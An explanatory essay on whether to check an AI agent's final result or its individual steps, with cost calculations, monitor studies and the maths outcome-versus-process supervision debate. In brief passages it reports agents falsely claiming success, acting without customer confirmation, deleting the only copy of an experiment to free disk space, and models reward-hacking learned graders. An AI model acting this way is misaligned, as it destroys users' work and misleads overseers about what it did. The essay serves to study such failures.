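# The case for verifying only the final output of an AI agent's run

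## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line. One task can take dozens or hundreds of actions. To check the work, many engineers and researchers look only at the result, for example by running tests on the finished code or looking up a booking in the database. Others also want to monitor the steps along the way, because an early mistake can waste all the work that follows and some actions can't be undone.

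### Runs, steps and traces

Developers use the word "agent" loosely. Some mean fully autonomous systems that operate over long periods, and others mean more tightly scripted ones, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a shorter working definition of an agent as a language model autonomously using tools in a loop.

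Suppose a traveller asks an airline's AI agent for the cheapest morning flight to Chicago on the 12th. The agent searches the timetable, reads the fare rules, calls the booking tool with the date in the wrong format, gets an error message, corrects the format, books the seat and answers "Your flight has been booked." Everything from the request to the answer is a *run*. In each *step* of the run, the agent reasons, acts (usually by calling a tool) and receives a response. The *trace*, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of the steps. Correcting the date format is an example of *self-recovery*, in which the agent resolves its own error as it continues the run, without outside help.

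Now suppose the agent misreads the request at the start and searches for flights on the 19th. Every later step goes smoothly, and the traveller ends up with a valid ticket for the wrong week. The misreading is the *decisive error*, the error that, in hindsight, determined the run's failure.

### Four things a checker can look at

- **The agent's claim of success.** "Your flight has been booked" is a sentence, and a model can produce it whether or not a booking exists.
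- **The end state**, meaning what the run leaves behind: files, database rows, a report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses the same flight example to separate the two: the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A *final check* examines the end state or the delivered result, once, after the agent stops.
- **The trace, read afterwards.** Such a *trace audit* comes as late as a final check, but the reader sees the route as well as the result.
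- **Each step as it happens.** A *step check* takes place during the run, on one step or every few steps, and can change what the agent does next.

An agent's claim that it has finished a task is a poor guide to whether it has. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) write in *Outcomes* that "agents are good at producing things that look done." In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, grading four recent systems on the reply alone gave success rates 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher than a strict grade that also required a correct end state and a valid trace. (Because the strict grade combined these two requirements, we can't tell how much of the gap checking the database alone would have removed.) The argument for final checks is therefore an argument for checking the end state. For a written report, the reply and the end state are nearly the same, since the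 text is what the agent delivers and there is no separate database to check.

A check can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* rejects or interrupts work that was right, as when a monitor halts the booking because the agent read the fare rules before searching instead of after. A *false pass* accepts work that was wrong. For example, a check that tests only whether the traveller has a reservation will accept the ticket for the 19th. The phrase "false positive" is best avoided, because writers on result verifiers use it for false passes and writers on failure monitors use it for false alarms.

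### The five premises

Advocates usually give three reasons for checking only the result. The conclusion needs two more, which mostly go unspoken.

1. The result can be checked cheaply and reliably.
2. Agents repair many of their own mid-run errors.
3. Step checks add cost, latency and false alarms.
4. Everything that matters shows in the end state.
5. The operator can throw a failed run away and repeat it without harm.

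If premises 1, 4 and 5 held without exception, a final check would be safe even for an agent that never repaired its own errors, because the operator would catch each failure at the end and try again. Premises 2 and 3 affect how many runs are wasted this way. A high rate of self-recovery, the evidence people cite most often, can therefore make final checks efficient, but it can't make up for a failure of premise 4 or 5.

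Anthropic's engineers come close to stating the whole argument in a 2025 post about their research system, in which a lead agent hands parts of a question to subagents. They observe that two runs from the same starting point can take completely different valid paths, one searching three sources and another ten. A grader who compares the run with a prescribed sequence will therefore reject good work. For agents that change stored data over many turns, Anthropic reports success with evaluating the end state rather than each turn. In a later testing guide, Anthropic advises more generally that checks on an exact order of tool calls are too rigid and that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took."

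Both documents qualify the argument. The post asks for right outcomes "while also following a reasonable process", and for complex workflows it recommends checkpoints at which particular changes should already have happened. The guide suggests grading the transcript too in some coding and customer-service tasks, and it tells developers to read transcripts regularly because otherwise they won't know whether their graders work. The argument appears without these qualifications in tooling. *Terminal-World* (2026), a project that generates tasks for command-line agents, uses a model to write the test scripts and instructs it to verify completion only: "do not inspect the agent's messages or tool traces."

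**Premise 1** goes back to what the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls the asymmetry of verification: some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes many trials to fill in and moments to check. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. (Whether it works, yes. The same layperson learns nothing about how it stores passwords.)

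Wei notes that the asymmetry is not universal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a proposed diet takes years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem at a glance, and test cases with ample coverage can establish a program's correctness in seconds. But somebody has to write the key or the tests, so a quick check often depends on work done earlier. That work is worthwhile for an airline that handles the same request thousands of times, but may not be for a task that comes up once.

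Final checks can also raise many false alarms, even when they are easy to run. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive software framework around the model, it scored 95%.

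**Premise 2** relies on feedback. An agent sees what its tools return, so it can notice a failed test or a rejected booking and try something else. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes the ability to recover from errors as part of what makes agents powerful. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes earlier guidance from the company that agents must gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step. This describes how agents recover but gives no rate. It also suggests that agents will recover little in tasks where the environment doesn't flag the error, as when the booking tool rejects a badly formatted date but accepts a wrong one, such as the 19th.

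**Premise 3** has two parts besides expense. The first is rigidity, which Anthropic's guide criticises. *DynSTEER* (2026) also objects that most existing trace evaluators rely on a single reference path and so penalise legitimate alternatives. This objection applies to checks that compare a run with a script, but much less to checks of whether an action is permitted or a number matches its source.

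The other part is disruption. In the experiments of *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), most of the harm to agents that usually succeeded came from interventions in the first steps, when the run was often already going well. Where intervening is more likely to spoil a sound run than to rescue a failing one, the paper recommends letting several runs finish and choosing among them, if there is computing power to spare. This is a final check that relies on premise 5, because it assumes that running the task several times does no harm.

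**Premise 4** has drawn doubts even from researchers who score agents by the end state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents deal with simulated shoppers and airline passengers and change records in a database. The score for a run is

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to a goal database worked out beforehand; the second is 1 if the agent's messages contained the information that the user needed. The formula has no term for the order of events or for consent. Yao and colleagues concede that r = 1 may be necessary without being sufficient, since an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against shop policy, and still leave exactly the right database.

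Premise 4 is easy to confuse with premise 1. A grader who reads the database without error satisfies premise 1 but still misses the absent confirmation. In the sample refund test in Anthropic's guide, the refund must show as processed, and the agent must also have called a tool to verify the customer's identity. The second requirement concerns how the agent reached the result, so a grader can check it only by reading the trace.

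**Premise 5** gets the least discussion. Anthropic's engineers mention in passing that they can't just restart their research agents after errors, because restarts are expensive and frustrate users, so they built the system to resume from where it was. Resuming is also risky when an agent acts on the outside world. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, under current methods of saving and restoring an agent's state, a restored agent can repeat a payment that has already gone through.

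### The case for looking earlier

Steps depend on one another, so an early error affects whatever the agent builds on it, and even a small chance of error per step adds up over a long run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and bioinformatics. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues traced the fault to a median point 18% of the way through. In 72% of those runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of these no agent acted on it. A check made only at the end comes after all the work in between, and it shows whether the run passed or failed but not where it went wrong. It can also come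 too late to prevent damage. One agent that Rahman and colleagues describe ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and was recorded as having solved its task. On this view, catching an error just after it happens saves the most work, and Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, expects step-level verification to catch failures far earlier and at far lower cost than waiting for the whole task to fail.

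There is a strong case against relying on the end state alone, but a weaker one for existing step checks. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures can't show how many early faults agents correct, and they used a language model as the annotator. Mittal measured how success declines with length on synthetic tasks, using mostly small or older models, and inferred the benefit of step checks from the shape of that decline. Step checks also need a checker that can recognise errors. The best of the six frontier models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, though a small model they trained for the purpose did better.

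### Use, scoring and training

People check agents' results for three purposes, and the premises don't fare equally well in each.

In *use*, somebody wants the result of this particular run. Anthropic sells a final check for this case, described in its *Define outcomes*. The developer writes a rubric, and a separate grader compares the finished artefact with it. The grader has its own context window so that the agent's choices don't sway the verdict. If the work falls short, the agent gets the criticism and tries again. The limit is three iterations by default and can be raised to 20. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, this check raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop.

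In *benchmark scoring*, researchers want to know how often a model succeeds, and no customer is waiting for any single result. Many routes may count as correct if they reach the target state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) scores conversational agents this way for simplicity and comparability, and notes in a footnote that the method overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

In *training*, the verdict becomes a reward that changes the model. *ClawGym II* (2026) uses a typical arrangement, in which unit tests or a model with a rubric evaluate the final workspace when the run stops, and the whole run receives one reward. Wei's essay is about training, and his "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks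 can run at once, the results have little noise, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A false pass does more harm in training than in scoring, because training reinforces whatever behavior produced it.

Premise 5 is very easy to satisfy in scoring and training, because each run starts in a clean, isolated copy of the environment and any flights the agent cancels are simulated. Premise 1 is also easier to satisfy there. Yao and colleagues rewrote their user instructions until only one final database was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find the ambiguous ones. An airline serving a live customer has no goal database to compare with, and the agent's cancellations affect real flights.

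## What final checks and step checks cost: a worked calculation

A small calculation shows how much each premise matters. The numbers are illustrative, except where they come from a named source.

### A final check with retries

Suppose the airline checks each booking once, after the agent stops. If the check rejects the booking, the airline discards the run and starts a new one. A run costs C and is right with probability p. The check costs v, rejects a share a of the right results (false alarms) and accepts a share b of the wrong ones (false passes). The chance that a run passes is therefore

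A = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

It takes 1/A attempts on average to get one acceptance, and the airline pays C + v for each attempt. So

cost per accepted result = (C + v)/A

wrong share of accepted results = (1 − p)b/A

Suppose a run costs 1 unit and a check costs 0.02. The agent is right 75% of the time, and the check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 10%. The probability that the check accepts a run is then A = 0.7125 + 0.025 = 0.7375. An accepted booking costs 1.38 units on average, and 3.4% of accepted bookings are wrong. Without the check, a booking would cost 1 unit and 25% would be wrong.

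*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expressions for a chain of steps with a check on each. The airline's case is a chain with one step. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The formula above reduces to this measure when the check is free and never errs, which would make the cost here 1.33.

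The false-pass rate has the most influence on how many wrong results get through:

| False-pass rate b | Cost per accepted result | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.43 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.38 | 3.4% |
| 30% | 1.30 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 14.9% |

The cost per *right* result is 1.43 in every row. A worse check looks cheaper only because it sends fewer runs back, so an operator who looked only at spending would choose the worst check in the table.

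False alarms mainly cost money. If a rises from 5% to 20% while b stays at 10%, the cost rises to 1.63 but the wrong share rises only to 4.0%. A database lookup is usually cheap enough to add little to the total, but a check done by a model can be expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) measured cost increases of up to 53.2 times from a single verifier on a single output. Even a check that cost only as much as the run would raise the airline's cost per accepted booking to 2.71.

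Requiring each booking to pass a second check with the same error rates would cut the wrong share to 0.4% and raise the cost to 1.53, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it again on the second run, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accordingly models repeated calls to a verifier as correlated.

### When retries don't start afresh

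The retry model requires independent attempts, clean restarts and unlimited retries. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because some tasks are harder than others and each retry repeats the same task.

Suppose the agent still succeeds 75% of the time on average, but its success rate is 90% on four fifths of the tasks and 15% on the rest. With the same check, the average cost rises from 1.38 to 1.84 and the wrong share from 3.4% to 8.4%. Nearly all of the extra errors come from the hard tasks, where 37% of accepted results are wrong, because the agent keeps trying and the check may accept a wrong result on any attempt. If the agent can't do a task at all, the check accepts a wrong result after ten attempts on average.

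Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming problems. They had models write solutions until one passed a basic set of unit tests, then checked that solution against a far more thorough set. The proportion of false passes grew with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems quickly and the hard ones remained. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. The study tested older models on single programs, not agents' runs, but the reasoning applies wherever difficulty varies and the check is imperfect.

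A limit on retries therefore reduces errors as well as controlling spending. In the mixed example, allowing at most three attempts cuts the wrong share from 8.4% to 5.5%, but 9% of tasks then come back without a result, and somebody has to deal with them.

The calculation assumes clean restarts, which is premise 5. At the original settings, the airline discards 0.36 runs for each one it accepts. If every discarded run leaves a stray booking that costs as much to cancel as a run costs to make, the cost per accepted booking rises from 1.38 to 1.74. No such figure exists for a payment that nobody can reverse.

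### Do errors compound?

All this depends on p, and a common objection is that p falls sharply in long runs. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023 about the text that language models produce. If each small unit of text has an error probability e, a sequence of n units is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. For an agent with 99% accuracy per step, the same formula gives a 60.5% chance of a flawless run over 50 steps and a 13.4% chance over 200.

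Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the assumptions openly: each step has the same, independent chance of being right, and the model never corrects itself. Agents do correct themselves. If the agent repairs a share s of its errors, the formula becomes

(1 − e(1 − s))^n

When s is one half, the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 60.5% to 77.8%. The table gives the retry model's results for these probabilities, using the same check as before. Costs are in units of one full run of the given length.

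| Run | Chance of success | Cost per accepted result | Wrong share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no repair | 60.5% | 1.66 | 6.4% |
| 50 steps, half of errors repaired | 77.8% | 1.34 | 2.9% |
| 200 steps, no repair | 13.4% | 4.77 | 40.5% |
| 200 steps, half of errors repaired | 36.7% | 2.48 | 15.4% |

Self-recovery helps a lot, but a final check that works well at 50 steps still accepts far too much bad work at 200. This happens because many more of the longer runs end in wrong results, not because the check gets worse.

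The correction adds three assumptions: every error has the same chance of repair, a repaired error leaves no damage, and the repair takes no extra steps that can go wrong. The airline's agent violates the first assumption because it repairs badly formatted dates but not wrong ones. If half its errors are of each kind, the formula still gives 77.8%. But the remaining errors are all ones that raised no error message, and a final check may well miss these more often than it would miss a random error.

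Some models do even worse than the uncorrected formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but its actual rate on those was 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist with a wrong call or hypothesis. Three stronger models in the same test still succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks.

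Sinha and colleagues offer one explanation for the difference. They gave models the simple job of keeping a running total of numbers from a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record held, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It says observed runs instead either go fine or go badly wrong, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which.

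### False alarms add up during a run

A final check can raise at most one false alarm per run, but a step check can raise one at every step. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate and the alarms are independent, a flawless 40-step run has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) of being interrupted at least once. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per step.

The 55% figure is too high if the false alarms cluster, as they would if a monitor repeatedly objected to one unusual but sound way of working. Still, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that when monitors judged traces one step at a time and a single flag was enough to reject a trace, the weakest monitor left only 17.8% of sound traces unflagged and the best left 96.7%.

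Another remedy, a statistical one, is to set the alarm threshold for the whole run instead of for each step, as *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does. The method records the highest alarm score in each of a set of past successful runs, then chooses a threshold that only a small share of those runs would have crossed. This controls the false-alarm rate per run however many steps the run has, provided that new runs resemble the old ones.

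That proviso does not always hold. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a small monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail, and calibrated it in a similar way, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the monitor wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, and 27.8% on a subset of the costlier SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs took a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, and Liang and colleagues think it plausible that the longer runs partly explain the difference, since they gave the monitor more chances to err.

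Even an accurate checker raises many unnecessary alarms when most steps are right. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a checker that catches 80% of the wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones raises 40 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones. If the agent would have repaired half of the 40 errors anyway, only 20 of the 87.5 alarms, or 23%, would be needed. A 40-step run would therefore average 3.5 alarms, including 0.8 needed ones.

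*AgentForesight* (2026) describes one such unneeded alarm. In a mathematics task, an agent assigned to verify the answer wrote that a value was wrong, then recalculated it one step later and found that it was right. The monitor had flagged the run because of this temporary mistake. It raised alarms in only 4 of 169 sound runs, so a monitor trained for the job can have a false alarm rate far below the 2% per step in the example.

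### What early stopping can save

Against these costs stands the waste of letting a doomed run continue. A share 1 − p of runs will fail. If step checks catch a share r of the fatal errors, at step t out of T, then stopping those runs at once saves on average

(1 − p) × r × (1 − t/T) × C

With p = 0.75, r = 0.3 and errors occurring a quarter of the way through a run, stopping early saves 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 5.6% of the cost of a run. An r of 0.3 is about the catch rate of the best frontier model in Rahman and colleagues' tests. If early stopping is the only benefit, step checks are worthwhile only if together they cost less than 5.6% of the run. With a check after each step, each check must cost less than about an eighteenth of the step it examines.

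The allowance shrinks further if the checks sometimes stop good runs. Liang and colleagues give the general condition. Let g be the share of total execution cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of that same total, and f the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. The cost per solved task falls only if

g > m + f

In the example, suppose the checks also stop 5% of good runs, again a quarter of the way in. Those stops save some execution too, so g rises to 8.4%, but subtracting the 5% for f leaves only 3.4% of a run for the checks. If the checks stop 13% of good runs, they save nothing overall, even before counting the work of checking.

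Step checks by a large model can exceed such a budget. On 425 bug-fixing runs that cost $28.44 in total, step checks by the larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20. The small monitor that Liang and colleagues trained cost $0.44 and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

That result also shows that the formula simplifies by treating all runs as equally expensive. The small monitor stopped only about 9 of the 425 runs, yet it avoided roughly 7% of the execution cost by Liang and colleagues' equation. Failed runs tended to be longer, and a few very expensive ones accounted for most of the savings. A monitor that catches few failures can therefore still save more than it costs if those failures are expensive enough.

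Several changes to the example turn the answer in favour of step checks. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the allowance rises from 5.6% to 15.8% of a run, and to 31.5% if the checks also catch 60% of fatal errors. Step checks are also easier to justify in expensive runs. If a check reads only the last few steps and costs 2 cents, the 5.6% allowance pays for two checks in a $1 run and 140 in a $50 run. But if the fatal error comes four fifths of the way through, the allowance at the original settings falls to 1.5%, because little of the run remains to save.

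Liang and colleagues' experiments show the effect with the same monitor and agent on two sets of tasks. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent succeeded in 77% of runs, and fell by 26.5% on the costlier SWE-bench Pro tasks, where it succeeded in 50%.

### Checks that repair as well as stop

Early stopping may also be less informative to the operator than it appears. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a monitor's accuracy remains when comparing good and bad runs by the same model on the same task. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks can still save money by stopping runs early, but a fresh attempt at the same task will have the same poor odds.

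A restart can do better if it keeps some of the earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) stopped bug-fixing agents that seemed likely to fail and restarted them with a clean conversation. In one version, the new run could inspect the old run's code edits and use or discard them. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%. For this to work, the monitor had to stop runs readily, at a setting that also stopped about a quarter of runs that would have succeeded. The paper's savings of 14.6% to 20.4% of execution tokens (the units of text that models process and operators pay for) came at a much stricter setting, which stopped too few runs for effective recovery.

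If the agent can return to a saved point, a check every few steps limits how much work an error can spoil. Zhao and colleagues give the expected cost for n steps with a check every k steps, each step having an error probability ε and each check costing c model calls:

(n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

A run of n steps that is checked every k steps has n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. Checking more often means spending more on checks but less on repeated work. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the best interval is close to the square root of c/ε, which is ten steps if the error rate is 1% per step and a check costs as much as one step.

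Zhao and colleagues tested this on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which erred on about 4.9% of steps. When a check counted as one model call, checking every four steps used the fewest calls, at 24.2 per chain. A single check at the end would have used about 38 by the formula. When a check counted as four calls, the best interval was eight steps, and when it counted as sixteen, the best choice was to check only at the end. The checker was a program that never erred, and Zhao and colleagues assumed the number of calls each check counted as. If that number grows in proportion to the number of steps a check covers, the formula favours checking every step.

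People who supervise agents face the same trade-off in time instead of money. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 participants supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Asking them to confirm the work at a few calculated points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with asking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. When participants checked only at the end and found a mistake, they had to search the whole run for its source and wait while the agent redid everything after it. Zhou and colleagues placed the checks using a model in which every error lasts until a person corrects it, so the model would schedule more interruptions than necessary for an agent that often repairs its own mistakes.

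## Mathematics: grading answers or grading steps

Both sides of the argument about agents borrow from an older dispute over how to train language models to solve mathematics problems. A model usually writes out its reasoning line by line and ends with an answer. *Outcome supervision* trains the model on feedback about the final answer only, while *process supervision* gives it feedback on each reasoning step. Outcome supervision is cheap because answers can be checked against an answer key, whereas grading steps has usually required human graders.

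Researchers also use both kinds of supervision to train a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. Its scores can serve as rewards in further training or help choose the best of several finished solutions.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, the researchers had a model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each system, human raters then looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions that had reached the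 right answer.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

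The two kinds of training gave similar rates of wrong answers, but answer-only training needed only one to four tokens of labels per question instead of hundreds. However, more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure for reasoning errors would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

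Uesato and colleagues also reduced faulty reasoning without step labels. When they trained the answer-only model against a reward model instead of directly against the answer key, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model had itself learned only from whether answers were right or wrong, yet its assessments of individual steps matched human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

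### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known evidence for process supervision is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used far more human feedback and a much harder set of problems, MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and in most solutions they stopped at the first mistake. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so a solution with one step rated at 0.3 scores at most 0.3.

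The step-trained model chose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues also ran tests on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The step-trained model scored 72.9%, an answer-trained model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller reward models trained on identical solutions. The large step-trained model supplied the labels in place of people. The models trained on step labels scored higher at every amount of data, even though only final answers counted toward the score. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because marking a long solution "wrong" doesn't show where the error is, while step labels do. They attribute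 the difference from the earlier result to scale, since in their data a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

In this experiment, the model finished every solution before the grader read any of it, and the grader's scores never trained the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment therefore did not test checking agents as they work, although it is often cited in favour of doing so. In the terms used for agents, it was a trace audit followed by a choice among completed runs, which relies on premise 5. Uesato and colleagues tried choosing after each step in early experiments, and this raised the final-answer error by 1–2% compared with choosing among whole solutions.

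Reading the reasoning still helps with newer models, though less when they are already strong. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that reads a summary of a model's reasoning and looks for the first error. They tested it on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with eight solutions per problem. Weighting the vote among the solutions' answers by the verifier's judgments raised accuracy from 63.8% to 68.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 96.7% to 98.3% for the much stronger Qwen3-235B.

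### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

The best-known example on the other side comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model, R1-Zero, on reasoning problems by rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with the key. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers suspected that human-defined ways of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones, which resembles the complaint in premise 3 that step checks are too rigid.

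For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training method compared each solution's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then each solution with a right answer gets A = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The value applies to the whole solution, so a faulty line in a solution with a right answer is reinforced as much as the sound lines around it.

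DeepSeek's developers tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for setting them aside. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether an intermediate step is right is also hard, because automated labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned grader also leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model under training learns to earn high scores without doing better work, and retraining the grader takes further resources. The developers add that their failures don't show the approach can't work.

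The third reason applies to grading answers as well as steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models of both kinds, preferring a program with an answer key to a learned model's score. The final check didn't cover everything they wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the later R1 model got extra training examples and a reward for keeping to one language. To grade R1 for harmful content, they applied a reward model to the reasoning as well as the final summary.

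Others dispute how fundamental the reward-hacking problem is. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces it mainly to the custom of adding up step rewards, and proposes using the lowest one instead, so that plausible steps can't make up for a bad one. Researchers have also found cheaper ways to train step graders. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model judges each step and then the whole solution, and is rewarded only for judging the outcome correctly. With 3,200 training solutions and no step labels, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions. As in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to recognise bad steps by learning to predict outcomes.

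### How much data does learning from outcomes need?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) presents a theorem that addresses the dispute in general terms. It considers runs in which each step earns a reward but the learning algorithm receives only the total. The algorithm fits a step-reward function whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and apply any method designed for process supervision.

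The theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can misjudge a new *policy* π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ)/n)

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, Ĵ(π) is the value implied by the fitted step rewards, n is the number of recorded runs, and M is the number of candidate reward functions. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

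C measures coverage. Each situation and action that the new policy might reach has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the recorded runs. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy does something that the recorded runs never contain, C is infinite and the result guarantees nothing.

Solving for n shows that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with H³ × C, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by eight if the other quantities stay fixed. The phrase "no harder statistically, up to polynomial factors in the horizon" means that learning from totals may take more data than learning from step rewards, but the extra factor grows as a fixed power of H, not exponentially.

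A simpler analysis would have compared the frequencies of entire runs. Suppose the recorded runs come from tossing a coin to pick one of two actions at each of 50 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. If earlier choices don't affect the situation at each step, C is 2, and H³ × C is 250,000. But the coin tosses have only a 1 in 2^50 chance of producing the new policy's whole sequence of actions, so the ratio for whole runs is about 10^15.

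The proof that totals can reveal step rewards uses the fact that many runs pass through the same situation after different beginnings and go on to different endings. A fitted function could overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, but errors that cancel in one run won't cancel in all of them.

That argument requires situations to recur, which is a problem for language models. Jia and colleagues note that when a model adds each token to its context, the last state contains the whole run, so C is essentially the ratio for whole runs. In the coin-toss example, C would jump from 2 to about 10^15. An agent that keeps its full history in its context has the same problem. Outcome supervision still compares well with process supervision, because the usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same C, but when C is this large, neither guarantee ensures learning from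 a realistic amount of data.

The theorem covers the amount of data required but not the amount of computation. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision comes from the limits of current algorithms. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that outcome rewards give no credit for the correct steps in a partly successful solution, while step graders' scores are often noisy.

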